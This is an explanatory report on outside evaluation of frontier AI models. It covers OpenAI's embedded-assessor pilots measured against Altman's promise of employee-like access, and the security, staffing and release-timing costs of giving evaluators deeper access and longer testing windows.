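In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the pilots' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

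Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx said such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. Anthropic's terms are more open, since the company encourages its staff to share information with METR.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

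Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run them. But he wrote that they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The evidence supports the critics on the narrow question of whether OpenAI has kept that promise, because Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

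The missing Slack messages matter most for questions about company practice, such as whether staff ignored a warning. Assessors testing capabilities would probably gain more from a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune and a large computing budget. Even full employee-level access would do little to restore the overload margin if assessors spent all their time on alignment.

### Costs of wider access

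Deeper access increases the security risks. Besides the leaks and misuse that developers already worry about, Charnock and colleagues mention that a tester who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is a practical concern because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which files, and rules that limit each person to the information their job requires.

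METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, which limits how much any one employee could leak. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because people still remember what they have learned.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of leading models, recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. This is standard security advice, but it is hard to apply to elicitation because testers often learn what they need only after a model fails in an unexpected way. A process for requesting more access, like Transluce's, works better if the developer responds within days.

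Protecting trade secrets has a different drawback. Anthropic's redactions show that a company can let an outsider see sensitive evidence without revealing it to competitors, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement on evidence it cannot examine. This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, especially as METR can disclose when a redaction matters.

Wider access also takes up developers' time, because staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and review drafts. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its pilot for their substantial effort. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison for each assessment and shared standards such as AEF-1, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every term from scratch. Developers should need much less time after the first few assessments.

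Testers have limited staff too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. In late 2025 METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Unless METR can hire replacements, each researcher it embeds with a developer leaves fewer people to write longer tasks or improve scaffolds. The new programs could therefore improve outside oversight while reducing how much capability elicitation outsiders do.

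The Forum suggests saving effort by matching the depth of an assessment to the risk. A check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far below a dangerous threshold, while a model close to the threshold might also need tests that outsiders design themselves. But somebody first has to establish how close the model is to the threshold, and a low score from a short test is weak evidence that it is far below.

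Longer windows can delay releases. Giving testers twenty business days with the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have pushed that model's release from November into December 2025. For a company in close competition, a delay of two or three weeks is a significant disadvantage. Assessments on a fixed schedule, like METR's, avoid this delay because they aren't tied to releases, but for the same reason they may miss a model that comes out between two assessments.

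An earlier window avoids the delay, but the tester may spend most of it on a version that nobody will use. One solution is to divide the window, with perhaps 12 days for an early checkpoint and eight for the final one. Testers could use the first part to prepare, as METR partly did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the second to rerun the tests and look for changes from the last stage of training. If the scores jumped, eight days might not be enough to find out why, and the developer would have to extend the window or release the model without knowing the cause.
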